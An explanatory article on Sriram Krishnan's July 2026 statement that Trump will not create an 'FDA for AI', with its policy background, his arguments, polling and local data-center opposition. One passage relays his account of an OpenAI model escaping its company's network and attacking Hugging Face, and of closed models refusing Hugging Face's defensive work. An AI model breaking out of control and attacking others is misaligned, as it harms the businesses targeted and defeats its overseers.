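# Sriram Krishnan's statement that Trump will not create an AI regulator

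## Krishnan and Trump's AI policy before July 2026

On July 3, 2026, the Financial Times published an interview in which Sriram Krishnan said there would be no "FDA for AI" under President Donald Trump. Krishnan had left his post as the White House's senior adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) three days earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies may sell them, and Krishnan meant that no government office would hold that kind of power over new AI models. The business news site PYMNTS reported the remark in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. The interview came weeks after the government had made the AI company Anthropic withdraw its most powerful model and had got its rival OpenAI to delay another, according to 凤凰网科技's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026).

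A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A regulator is a government body with legal power to set rules for an industry and penalize companies that break them. A licensing regime is a narrower legal rule that bars a company from releasing a product until a government body gives permission. Regulators often have licensing power, but not always. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against a false advertisement after it has run, but advertisers don't have to submit advertisements to it beforehand. The FDA both regulates and licenses medicines, so "an FDA for AI" means a regulator that can stop a release. Drug makers must first show in controlled clinical trials that a drug is safe and works, a process that the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from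 bureaucratic control* describes in order to argue against copying it.

### Krishnan, Sacks and the White House job

Krishnan came to government from the technology industry. A native of Chennai, India, he moved to the United States in 2007 to join Microsoft, where he worked on the Windows Azure cloud service in its early days. He later held senior product posts at Meta, where he worked on mobile advertising, and at Twitter. *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026) reports that he advised Elon Musk on remaking Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022. From 2021 to 2024, Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ran its first office abroad, in London. Trump announced Krishnan's appointment in December 2024, which drew controversy over Krishnan's support for skilled immigration (Brady, 2026).

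Krishnan began work a few hours before he was formally an employee. In late July 2026, he told the lawyer John Quinn on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that he had entered the White House on a guest pass to brief officials about DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had just come out and that people "all the way to the Oval Office" wanted to understand. He described the overall aim of his job as winning an AI race with China. Within two weeks he was at an AI summit in Paris, where, by his account, ambassadors of allied countries complained to him that the previous administration had kept American technology from them.

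Krishnan shared the AI portfolio with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former chief operating officer of PayPal. Trump had named Sacks "AI and crypto czar" on December 5, 2024, to guide policy on both subjects (Fortune, 2024). The role was not full-time, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. Their division of labor seems to have been informal. Sacks had a higher profile and a wider brief than Krishnan, whose title covered only AI. When Krishnan left, Sacks credited him with work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy", as quoted in Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026). In March 2026, Sacks was stepping back from daily work and Krishnan took a position at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, according to an Axios headline preserved in Ben's Bites' *Inside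 David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*.

On June 6 Krishnan announced on X that he would leave his post at the end of the month. *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that he gave no reason and said only that he wanted to help with large challenges that AI poses for the country. Constantin reports that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. So he could not commit the government to anything when he ruled out an AI regulator on July 3. He told Quinn this and added that he still talked to his former colleagues all the time.

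### From Biden's order to the fight with the states

Trump's AI policy began as a reversal of President Joe Biden's. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release, according to *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, in the technology newsletter Platformer. Trump's advisers attacked the policy as heavy-handed, but it was not a licensing regime, because developers did not need the government's permission to release a model.

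Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through an order whose title describes such measures as "harmful", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The administration considered the testing rule overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Krishnan objected more broadly, telling Quinn that Biden's team had looked purely at existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and had mishandled the race with China. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. It also called for a national plan, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

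At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center continued to test models.

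The plan, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, appeared on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to a summary by the law firm MBHB, *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Under its first instruction on innovation, the White House budget office is to find existing federal regulations that hold AI back and revise or repeal them, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The plan's goal of a private sector free of "bureaucratic red tape" is very close to the language Krishnan used a year later. Sacks, Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) and the science adviser Michael Kratsios signed the introduction, which Chiang reproduces. Krishnan did not sign it, but he had a central part in the work and told Quinn he was very proud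 of it. He also insisted that the plan dealt with AI's risks at many levels, and that critics who saw a later change of position had overlooked this.

After the federal testing rule ended, states became the main source of new AI rules. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Brady says Krishnan was instrumental in drafting the order. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Up to that point, the administration had consistently held that developers did not have to give the federal government test results and that states should add as few rules as possible.

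### What Anthropic disclosed in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Over a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of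 the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had an equally powerful tool. The company also said it was talking with US officials about what the model could do. Krishnan recalls that the administration knew about Mythos a week or two before the announcement.

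Anthropic had an interest in making impressive claims about its own product, so an outside test carries some weight. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Mythos also failed a second simulation, built around industrial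 equipment. A newer version later completed both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

Officials in Washington were worried about weakly defended systems. Krishnan told Quinn that Vance trusted Microsoft or Apple to protect themselves but kept asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana with a small security budget. The think tank CSIS reports in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms.

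### How opinion inside the administration divided

The warning came from Anthropic, which was already in a fight with the government. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer observed that by early May one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The White House meanwhile opposed the company's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120.

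Bessent urged caution. His worries about the financial sector persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On May 5 Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company, said they would give the government early access to their models. Constantin credits Krishnan with helping to broker the arrangement. The Commerce Department's renamed center was to review the models. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, Fortune (2026) reported.

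The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went much further. He said the White House was studying an order under which developers could release risky models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Krishnan, who had joined Hassett's council in March, rejected the FDA comparison in July.

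Within hours, Wiles replied on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this to mean that FDA-style approval was unlikely. That reading goes a little beyond her words, which do not mention approval, but later events confirmed it.

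Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) reported. Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had talked the White House out of signing, according to the news site Semafor. They found allies among "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible with few restraints, on the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. The council's head had proposed drug-style approval and Vance had worried about the water plant, so people disagreed within offices as much as between them. The postponed draft would not have created a licensing regime either, Semafor's sources said, and OpenAI supported it.

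On June 2, Trump signed an order requesting voluntary cooperation and disclaiming any licensing requirement, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Sacks said the same day that the order would not turn into an "FDA for AI", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The phrase was therefore already the administration's standard denial when Krishnan used it a month later.

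Officials still disagreed about who should be in charge. Axios reported in mid-June that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had moved too slowly. By then Lutnick had taken the lead, having signed the letter that placed Anthropic's models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

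### Timeline, April to July 3, 2026

- **April 7:** Anthropic discloses Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- **May 5:** Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to their models.
- **May 6:** Hassett compares future AI review to drug approval; Wiles replies on X.
- **May 21:** Trump postpones the executive order.
- **June 2:** Trump signs a revised order with voluntary review.
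- **June 6:** Krishnan announces that he is leaving.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic, which takes down its Fable and Mythos models.
- **June 30:** Krishnan leaves the White House.
- **July 3:** The Financial Times publishes his interview.

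## What Krishnan said and what he ruled out

In the Financial Times interview, Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said Trump had opposed "burdensome, onerous, bureaucratic red tape" from day one and that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". He argued that a central agency would be "sand in the gears", because companies would need "a team of lawyers" to launch a model. He added that this was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", as quoted by PYMNTS. The prediction covers only Trump's presidency.

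Krishnan had already left his post as adviser when he gave the interview, which 凤凰网科技 described as his first in-depth one since leaving. PYMNTS and ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026) wrongly called him the "outgoing" adviser. The mistake matters because ChinaTechNews presented his words as the administration's own position. It also reported that, instead of a regulator, he wanted a voluntary arrangement in which leading AI companies, chipmakers and cybersecurity experts would work with government agencies to find security risks before a release. He partly blamed AI companies themselves for the public backlash against AI.

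Krishnan gave a much longer account on July 28 to John Quinn, whose podcast *Law, disrupted* released it on August 7. Quinn was a friendly host. His law firm represents Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan used to work, and Quinn said he agreed with much of the policy. But he asked whether the administration had flip-flopped by first opposing regulation and then holding back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Krishnan disputed that description.

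### The line between a license and a "heads up"

Krishnan told Quinn that the administration would never have "a huge bureaucracy for AI". He described a company's lawyers applying to a government agency and waiting months for approval before the company can launch a model. He also recalled the June executive order as a promise that the country would "never have a regulatory body or a licensing regime for AI", though he admitted he had forgotten the exact text. An executive order cannot guarantee this permanently, because a president can revoke it.

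Krishnan's description combines a central agency, a formal license, months of waiting and a need for lawyers, which don't have to go together. An agency can exist without licensing power, and a license could be quick if, for instance, a small office had to answer within two weeks. He clearly ruled out that combination, and he ruled out a license by name. But most of his complaints were about slowness and paperwork, which a light form of licensing might avoid.

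Krishnan also rejected an international regulator. Quinn had mentioned that China's president, Xi Jinping, was talking about international standards and controls. Krishnan replied that the United States should not hand its lead to "a bunch of bureaucrats" abroad who did not have American interests at heart. He compared the idea to the cookie notices that European privacy rules have spread across the web. But he wanted AI companies from allied countries to take part in any system the industry set up.

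Krishnan said the administration could oppose red tape and still act when something threatened national infrastructure. He wanted companies to give the government "a heads up" about a few models with strong hacking ability, so that the people who protect the country's systems could see them "maybe a few days" before attackers did. He said "the government doesn't care" if a model is merely very good at something else.

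He was less precise about which abilities would count. He spoke of "high cyber and, you know, other capabilities", and later mentioned biology. A rule for hacking tools would cover few models today, but one that included "other capabilities" could cover many more.

A heads up also leaves the final decision with the company, which informs the government and then releases the model when it chooses. Under a license, the government can refuse. Quinn asked directly whether the government could look at a model and block it. Krishnan did not say no. He quoted Wiles on winners and losers and said the government was not in the business of "putting down red flags". He then called the question "theoretical and moot" because, he said, the companies and the government wanted the same thing and worked together well.

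In June, the Commerce Department's export controls had already led Anthropic to take down two models. Krishnan said the government stepped in because it felt "caught by surprise" and wanted time to make critical systems safe. That may be a good reason to step in, but it doesn't define the limits of the government's power. He did not say who decides that infrastructure is in danger, or how long the government may hold a model back. Quinn did not press him on either point.

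### His reasons

Krishnan's first objection was delay. He told Quinn that the next 18 months to two years would be critical and that models would keep improving faster. If so, a review lasting several months could use up much of the time in which a model is still among the best. As an example of the effect of heavy rules, he said he couldn't use Meta's Muse Spark model while traveling in Europe that summer. According to him, Meta had given up on launching it there because it was too complicated. He was arguing against separate rules in all 50 states, but the worry about delay is the same. This is only one case, and Krishnan was guessing at or repeating Meta's motives.

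He also thought delay could make the country less safe. He believed the best way to handle AI's risks was "more technology, more innovation", and he called Mythos "amazing for America" because defenders could use it to repair their software. This argument against a license is weaker than it looks, because a delayed public release doesn't have to leave defenders without the model. Anthropic gave them Mythos while keeping it from the public.

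China was the reason he gave most often. "This race is ours to lose," he said, but he thought the American lead was small. He pointed to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, had released some that came very close to the best models in the world. American open-weight models were near the Chinese ones, he said, "but probably not ahead". If the lead is only a few months, an American review that takes months could erase it. A US license also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally dangerous model.

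This argument depends on how long the review takes. Krishnan accepted a delay of a few days, so he did not believe that every delay would lose the race. A small lead also makes early access more urgent for defenders, who would have less time to fix their systems before a comparable model became available to everyone.

Krishnan told another story to show why American open-weight models mattered. He said news had broken a week earlier that an OpenAI model had escaped from the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with leading closed models, which run only on their makers' terms. They refused because the work looked like hacking, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Krishnan concluded that safeguards can be so strict that they hinder defenders. But those were the companies' own safeguards,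 not government rules. And people who want a regulator worry about just this kind of event, in which an American company's model breaks out and attacks another business.

Krishnan's third reason was that the government should not pick winners and losers. He did not explain how a license would do this. One possible argument is that an agency that decides which models may launch also decides which companies earn money from them. Another is that large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than startups can, a point he did make about state laws. But a licensing law can apply the same test to every company. The administration's own practice was harder to reconcile with his principle. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described it on June 18 as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Stopping one named company's product favors its competitors, at least for a while,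 so this seems the weakest of his arguments.

His last reason was that the industry knows more than the government. AI companies "have the talent, they have the compute, they have the technology skills", he said, and should therefore write the rules for the most dangerous models. He compared this to the Motion Picture Association of America, through which film studios rated their own movies so that government officials would not have to. He used the comparison to support a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for industry self-regulation.

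Although the companies surely know their own models best, they still have an incentive to release a profitable product early, and a mistake about a hacking tool could do far more damage than a mistake about a movie's rating. Governments can also build expertise. The Commerce Department's testing center and Britain's AI Security Institute were already evaluating advanced models.

### The claim about nuclear reactors

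Krishnan used nuclear power as an example of how approval agencies block progress. "Before this administration, for thirty plus years, not a single reactor was approved," he told Quinn. This is false. On February 9, 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses U.S. reactors, voted 4–1 to let Southern Company build two at its Vogtle site in Georgia, as Daly reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves first new nuclear plant in 3 decades* (2012).

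The commission issued the Vogtle licenses the next day and licensed reactors at other sites in the following years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*. A combined license lets a company build and operate a reactor. The table below draws on that page, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of applications and *New Nuclear Plant Status*, a list from the industry's trade group, NEI.

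| Plant | Reactors | Application filed | License issued | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 2 | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 |
| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.6 |
| South Texas Project, Texas | 2 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 |
| Levy, Florida | 2 | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8.2 |
| William States Lee, South Carolina | 2 | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 |
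| North Anna, Virginia | 1 | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 |
| Turkey Point, Florida | 2 | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8.8 |

That makes 12 reactors in a little over six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licensed two at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Another of the commission's tables shows that by September 2024 it had given the company Kairos a permit to build a small test reactor in Tennessee.

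Krishnan was probably thinking of an earlier gap in approvals. The Vogtle reactors were the first in more than 30 years to get construction approval, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves construction of first nuclear units in 30 years* (2012). The commission had last approved a plant's construction in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The gap ended under President Barack Obama, almost 13 years before Trump's second term began. Companies filed all seven applications in the table in 2007 or later, so the commission did not spend those decades reviewing them.

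The true figures still give Krishnan some support. Even the fastest of these licenses took almost four years, and the slowest took nine and a half. A wait like that would be much worse for an AI model, which newer models soon overtake, than for a reactor that can run for decades. But the dates don't show how much of the delay came from the commission rather than the applicants. NEI listed only Vogtle as under construction, so something other than the regulator must have been holding back the other licensed projects.

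Krishnan offered less evidence about the FDA itself. He referred to "all these stories of the bureaucracy involved" but gave no numbers.

### Whether Krishnan spoke for Trump

"I don't speak for the administration anymore," Krishnan told Quinn, calling himself a private citizen. But he kept saying "we", and asked Quinn to excuse the habit. The podcast's written introduction, *Inside White House AI Policy*, says he "largely developed" the AI Action Plan. He had also worked on the administration's plans for a national AI framework, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He was therefore a good source on what the White House thought up to the end of June, but could only make an informed guess about what it thought after that. He also had a reason to describe the policy as consistent, since he had helped make it.

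Officials still in government had been saying much the same. Krishnan's line about winners and losers was almost word for word what Wiles had posted on X on May 6, as Bloomberg Government reported. Wiles also wrote that the administration's strategy "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, which drew on Politico's reporting. Several lobbyists and policy advisers told Politico they still had no clear idea where the White House stood.

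Hassett changed his message within days of comparing future AI review to drug approval. On May 11 he told CNBC that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). But he also said officials were working with companies to make sure, before release, that models would not cause extreme harm.

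The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed "one-size-fits-all regulation" of AI but wanted existing agencies to keep regulating it in their own fields, as quoted in IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. He wanted the FDA, for example, to keep regulating AI tools that diagnose disease, so "No FDA for AI" did not mean exempting AI products from FDA regulation.

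Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael were pushing for tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, while Wiles and Bessent favored a voluntary framework, TechCentral.ie reported. Hegseth and Michael mainly feared that China would get hold of the technology. Export controls address that fear more directly than an approval process like the one for drugs would, so the two could get tighter restrictions without the AI regulator Krishnan ruled out.

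Trump's own words are better evidence of his position than any adviser's. The day before the Financial Times published its interview, he told CNBC's Joe Kernen that AI needed "some guard rails" but that "you want to do as little as possible", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He added that when the government saw a "bad player" and a little danger, "we stop the player quickly and effectively", and that it had recently done so. Trump did not name the player, as Subramanian noted in *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*, but the government had just clashed with Anthropic over its new models. Trump agreed with Krishnan on the main point, but he was much more open about the power to stop a company, which Krishnan dismissed as moot later that month.

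Trump's behavior in May also fits the prediction. He called off the signing of his AI order an hour beforehand, saying it might slow innovation, even though the draft made compliance voluntary for AI developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Since he hesitated over voluntary review, he was unlikely to create an agency that could refuse a release. In October he was calling for the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

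## The public opposition to data centers

Krishnan ruled out a federal license for AI models, but AI companies already need local governments' permission to build data centers, the large buildings full of computer servers where their models run. The biggest ones built for AI can use as much electricity as a city. In 2026 residents of nearly every state organized to stop new ones. A county board that rejects a data center isn't acting as an AI regulator, because it doesn't examine any models. But by the time Krishnan gave his interview, anger at the AI industry was stopping construction, and he had an explanation for that anger.

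### Where residents can stop a project

Some data center developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may not hear of a project until it is well advanced. Some states now restrict these agreements, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* from Data Center Watch (2026), a research project that tracks the opposition.

If the land is zoned for farms or houses, the developer must ask the local government to rezone it. A planning or zoning commission usually holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and then elected officials decide. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million project in July 2024, but the city council approved it two months later. The case comes from *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch's first national survey.

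The site also needs power, so a utility may have to build a substation and transmission lines, sometimes close to homes. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion project by three votes to two in October 2024, but Dominion Energy still had to build a substation and lines for it, which gave opponents another target. Water for cooling can be another hurdle. The Fort Worth developer still had to satisfy the city's water rules after winning the council's vote. Operators promote closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, but critics say a large enough campus can still strain local supplies, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

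Many states and counties offer tax breaks to attract data centers, and officials can refuse or withdraw them. The projected cost of the Texas sales-tax exemption is approaching $3.3 billion, according to research by the group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Opponents who lose at every step can still go to court or vote officials out. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month.

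Local governments can also impose a moratorium, which stops all new projects for a set time while officials write rules. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium on June 30, 2026. Independence County, Arkansas, chose one that runs through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a data center there. Harpersville, Alabama, had no proposal either when it adopted a six-month pause in August.

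States have begun to do the same. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium. New York, under a Democratic governor, later started the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections and ordered an audit.

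Data Center Watch pointed out that local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over delays to data centers.

### Amazon in King George County, Virginia

King George County approved a $6 billion Amazon data center project in December 2023. The deal included a tax abatement and a performance agreement setting out each side's obligations. Some residents had opposed the project because they worried it would strain roads, utilities and other local resources.

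Then a newly elected Board of Supervisors voted in early 2024 to renegotiate. At a meeting in March the board's chair, T.C. Collins, accused Amazon of hiring a company to "dig up dirt on people" and said the county was "ready to go to war". In April the board voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, which could have become farmland again. The county wanted better infrastructure and wider buffers around the site. The two sides also disagreed about whether the original agreement was enforceable, and in March 2025 they still had not settled.

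Amazon had approval and a tax break but still could not count on building. An election had changed who sat on the board, so the opponents didn't need to win a lawsuit or prove harm. This may be a worse obstacle for a company than the federal application process Krishnan described, since a later board can reopen a decision the company thought was final.

### How much construction the opposition has stopped

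Local opposition disrupted at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. The group's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reported at least $156 billion in disrupted projects for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, Fortune (2026) reported.

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that does AI research and "red-teaming", or testing AI systems by attacking them, as Gizmodo explained. The project isn't an activist group. It describes its research as nonpartisan and sells detailed versions of its reports. Its staff compile the data with the help of large language models, according to the consulting firm Exponent (2025).

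"Disrupted" covers projects that Data Center Watch classes as blocked or delayed. In its first survey, a project was blocked if local authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew because of local opposition. It was delayed if something such as a lawsuit or a long regulatory review had upset the original schedule but the developer was still seeking approval. The group warned against blaming the delays on opposition alone, because power supply and market conditions matter too.

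These definitions can make the totals look more final than they are. In the first survey, $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects came from one development near Phoenix. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area that August, with the mayor's support. The $46 billion total for delayed projects included the full value of Amazon's $6 billion project in King George and of the $3 billion Powhatan project, which already had approval. So the $130 billion figure for early 2026 is better read as the value of projects in trouble than as money that companies will never spend.

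In the second quarter, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that opposition had blocked or delayed, about half the first quarter's value. These still made up more than half of the large projects it began tracking in those months. The number of opposition groups barely grew, from 833 to 843, though they were active in every state except Hawaii. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), by the climate firm Carbon Direct, also gives a much smaller estimate, valuing the projects stalled, blocked or withdrawn from January 2024 to May 2026 at $137 billion to $172 billion.

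Public opposition has made building data centers slower and riskier, but construction still reached a record. Data center capacity in the main US markets rose to 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of it was vacant, according to the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Builders were constrained by the need for local approval as well as by electricity and fiber connections. Some developers are suing to overturn refusals, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

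### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Pollsters usually ask about either data centers near people's homes or rules for AI models, which are separate issues. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, from the University of Pennsylvania, covers both. The table compares its results with those of three other polls: AP-NORC's, from Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; one for the news site The Center Square, reported by Columbia Gorge News; and one by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favors stronger AI rules, reported by the Star-Telegram.

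| Pollster | Dates, 2026 | Sample | Subject of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers "in your area" | 61% oppose, 14% support |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Noble Predictive Insights, for The Center Square | June 1–4 | 2,585 registered voters | Amount of government regulation of AI | 45% too little, 13% too much |
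| AIPI | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | A "formal review process" before wide release of models | 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans support |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Most people who have an opinion want more regulation, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In June, Annenberg and The Center Square got answers 23 points apart to similar questions. Only AIPI asked about something close to an FDA for AI, and even a "formal review" would not necessarily let the government refuse a release. These results show that few people share Krishnan's worry about too much regulation, but not that a majority wants the licensing regime he ruled out.

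AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the AP's own story, reports that slightly under half said so of competing with China. Krishnan's most frequent argument against a regulator therefore rested on a goal that the public ranked lower. Trump's handling of AI got 31% approval and 67% disapproval.

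Annenberg's results are the best evidence on whether people oppose data centers because they want AI regulated. The center asked the same questions in February and March and again in the summer. Over those four months, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, the largest change on any AI question. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which is not a statistically significant change. If growing fear of AI had driven people to oppose data centers, both numbers should have risen.

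Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But heavy users were almost as likely as nonusers to oppose a data center in their area, at 60% compared with 64%.

Opposition to data centers overlaps somewhat with support for AI regulation. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data center (69% to 54%) and to want more AI regulation (80% to 58%), though each view had a majority in both parties. Someone who distrusts AI companies could easily hold both views. But the polls contain no evidence that one causes the other, and a politician might address one set of complaints without addressing the other.

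### Krishnan's explanation

Krishnan argued that AI companies had talked too much about mass job losses and threats to humanity's survival, and should have explained how AI could improve healthcare, productivity and daily life, ChinaTechNews reported. Sacks had made nearly the same complaint in June. He blamed AI chief executives for hyping the technology's risks and said that "Dario and Sam", meaning Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had only begun to take back their claims about job losses, according to Fortune (2026).

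Companies' talk about extinction doesn't explain much of the opposition to data centers. The common complaints in Data Center Watch's first survey were higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. Residents often opposed projects even after developers told them about the benefits, mainly jobs and tax revenue.

Household costs seem to affect support for data centers a great deal. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a poll in which nearly a third of people who supported a local data center changed their minds if it would cost local households $5 a month. At $50 a month, only a third of them still supported it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites another poll, in which 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern,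 ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, complained that the cost of new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers.

Krishnan's explanation works better for the wider unease about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, Americans who expected AI to harm employment outnumbered those who expected it to help by 46 percentage points, and AI executives had indeed predicted heavy job losses. But people can also reach that conclusion on their own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. Better advertising of AI's benefits for healthcare would not reassure him about his job. The public was also already optimistic about medicine, with 57% expecting AI to help medical research and 16% expecting it to do harm.

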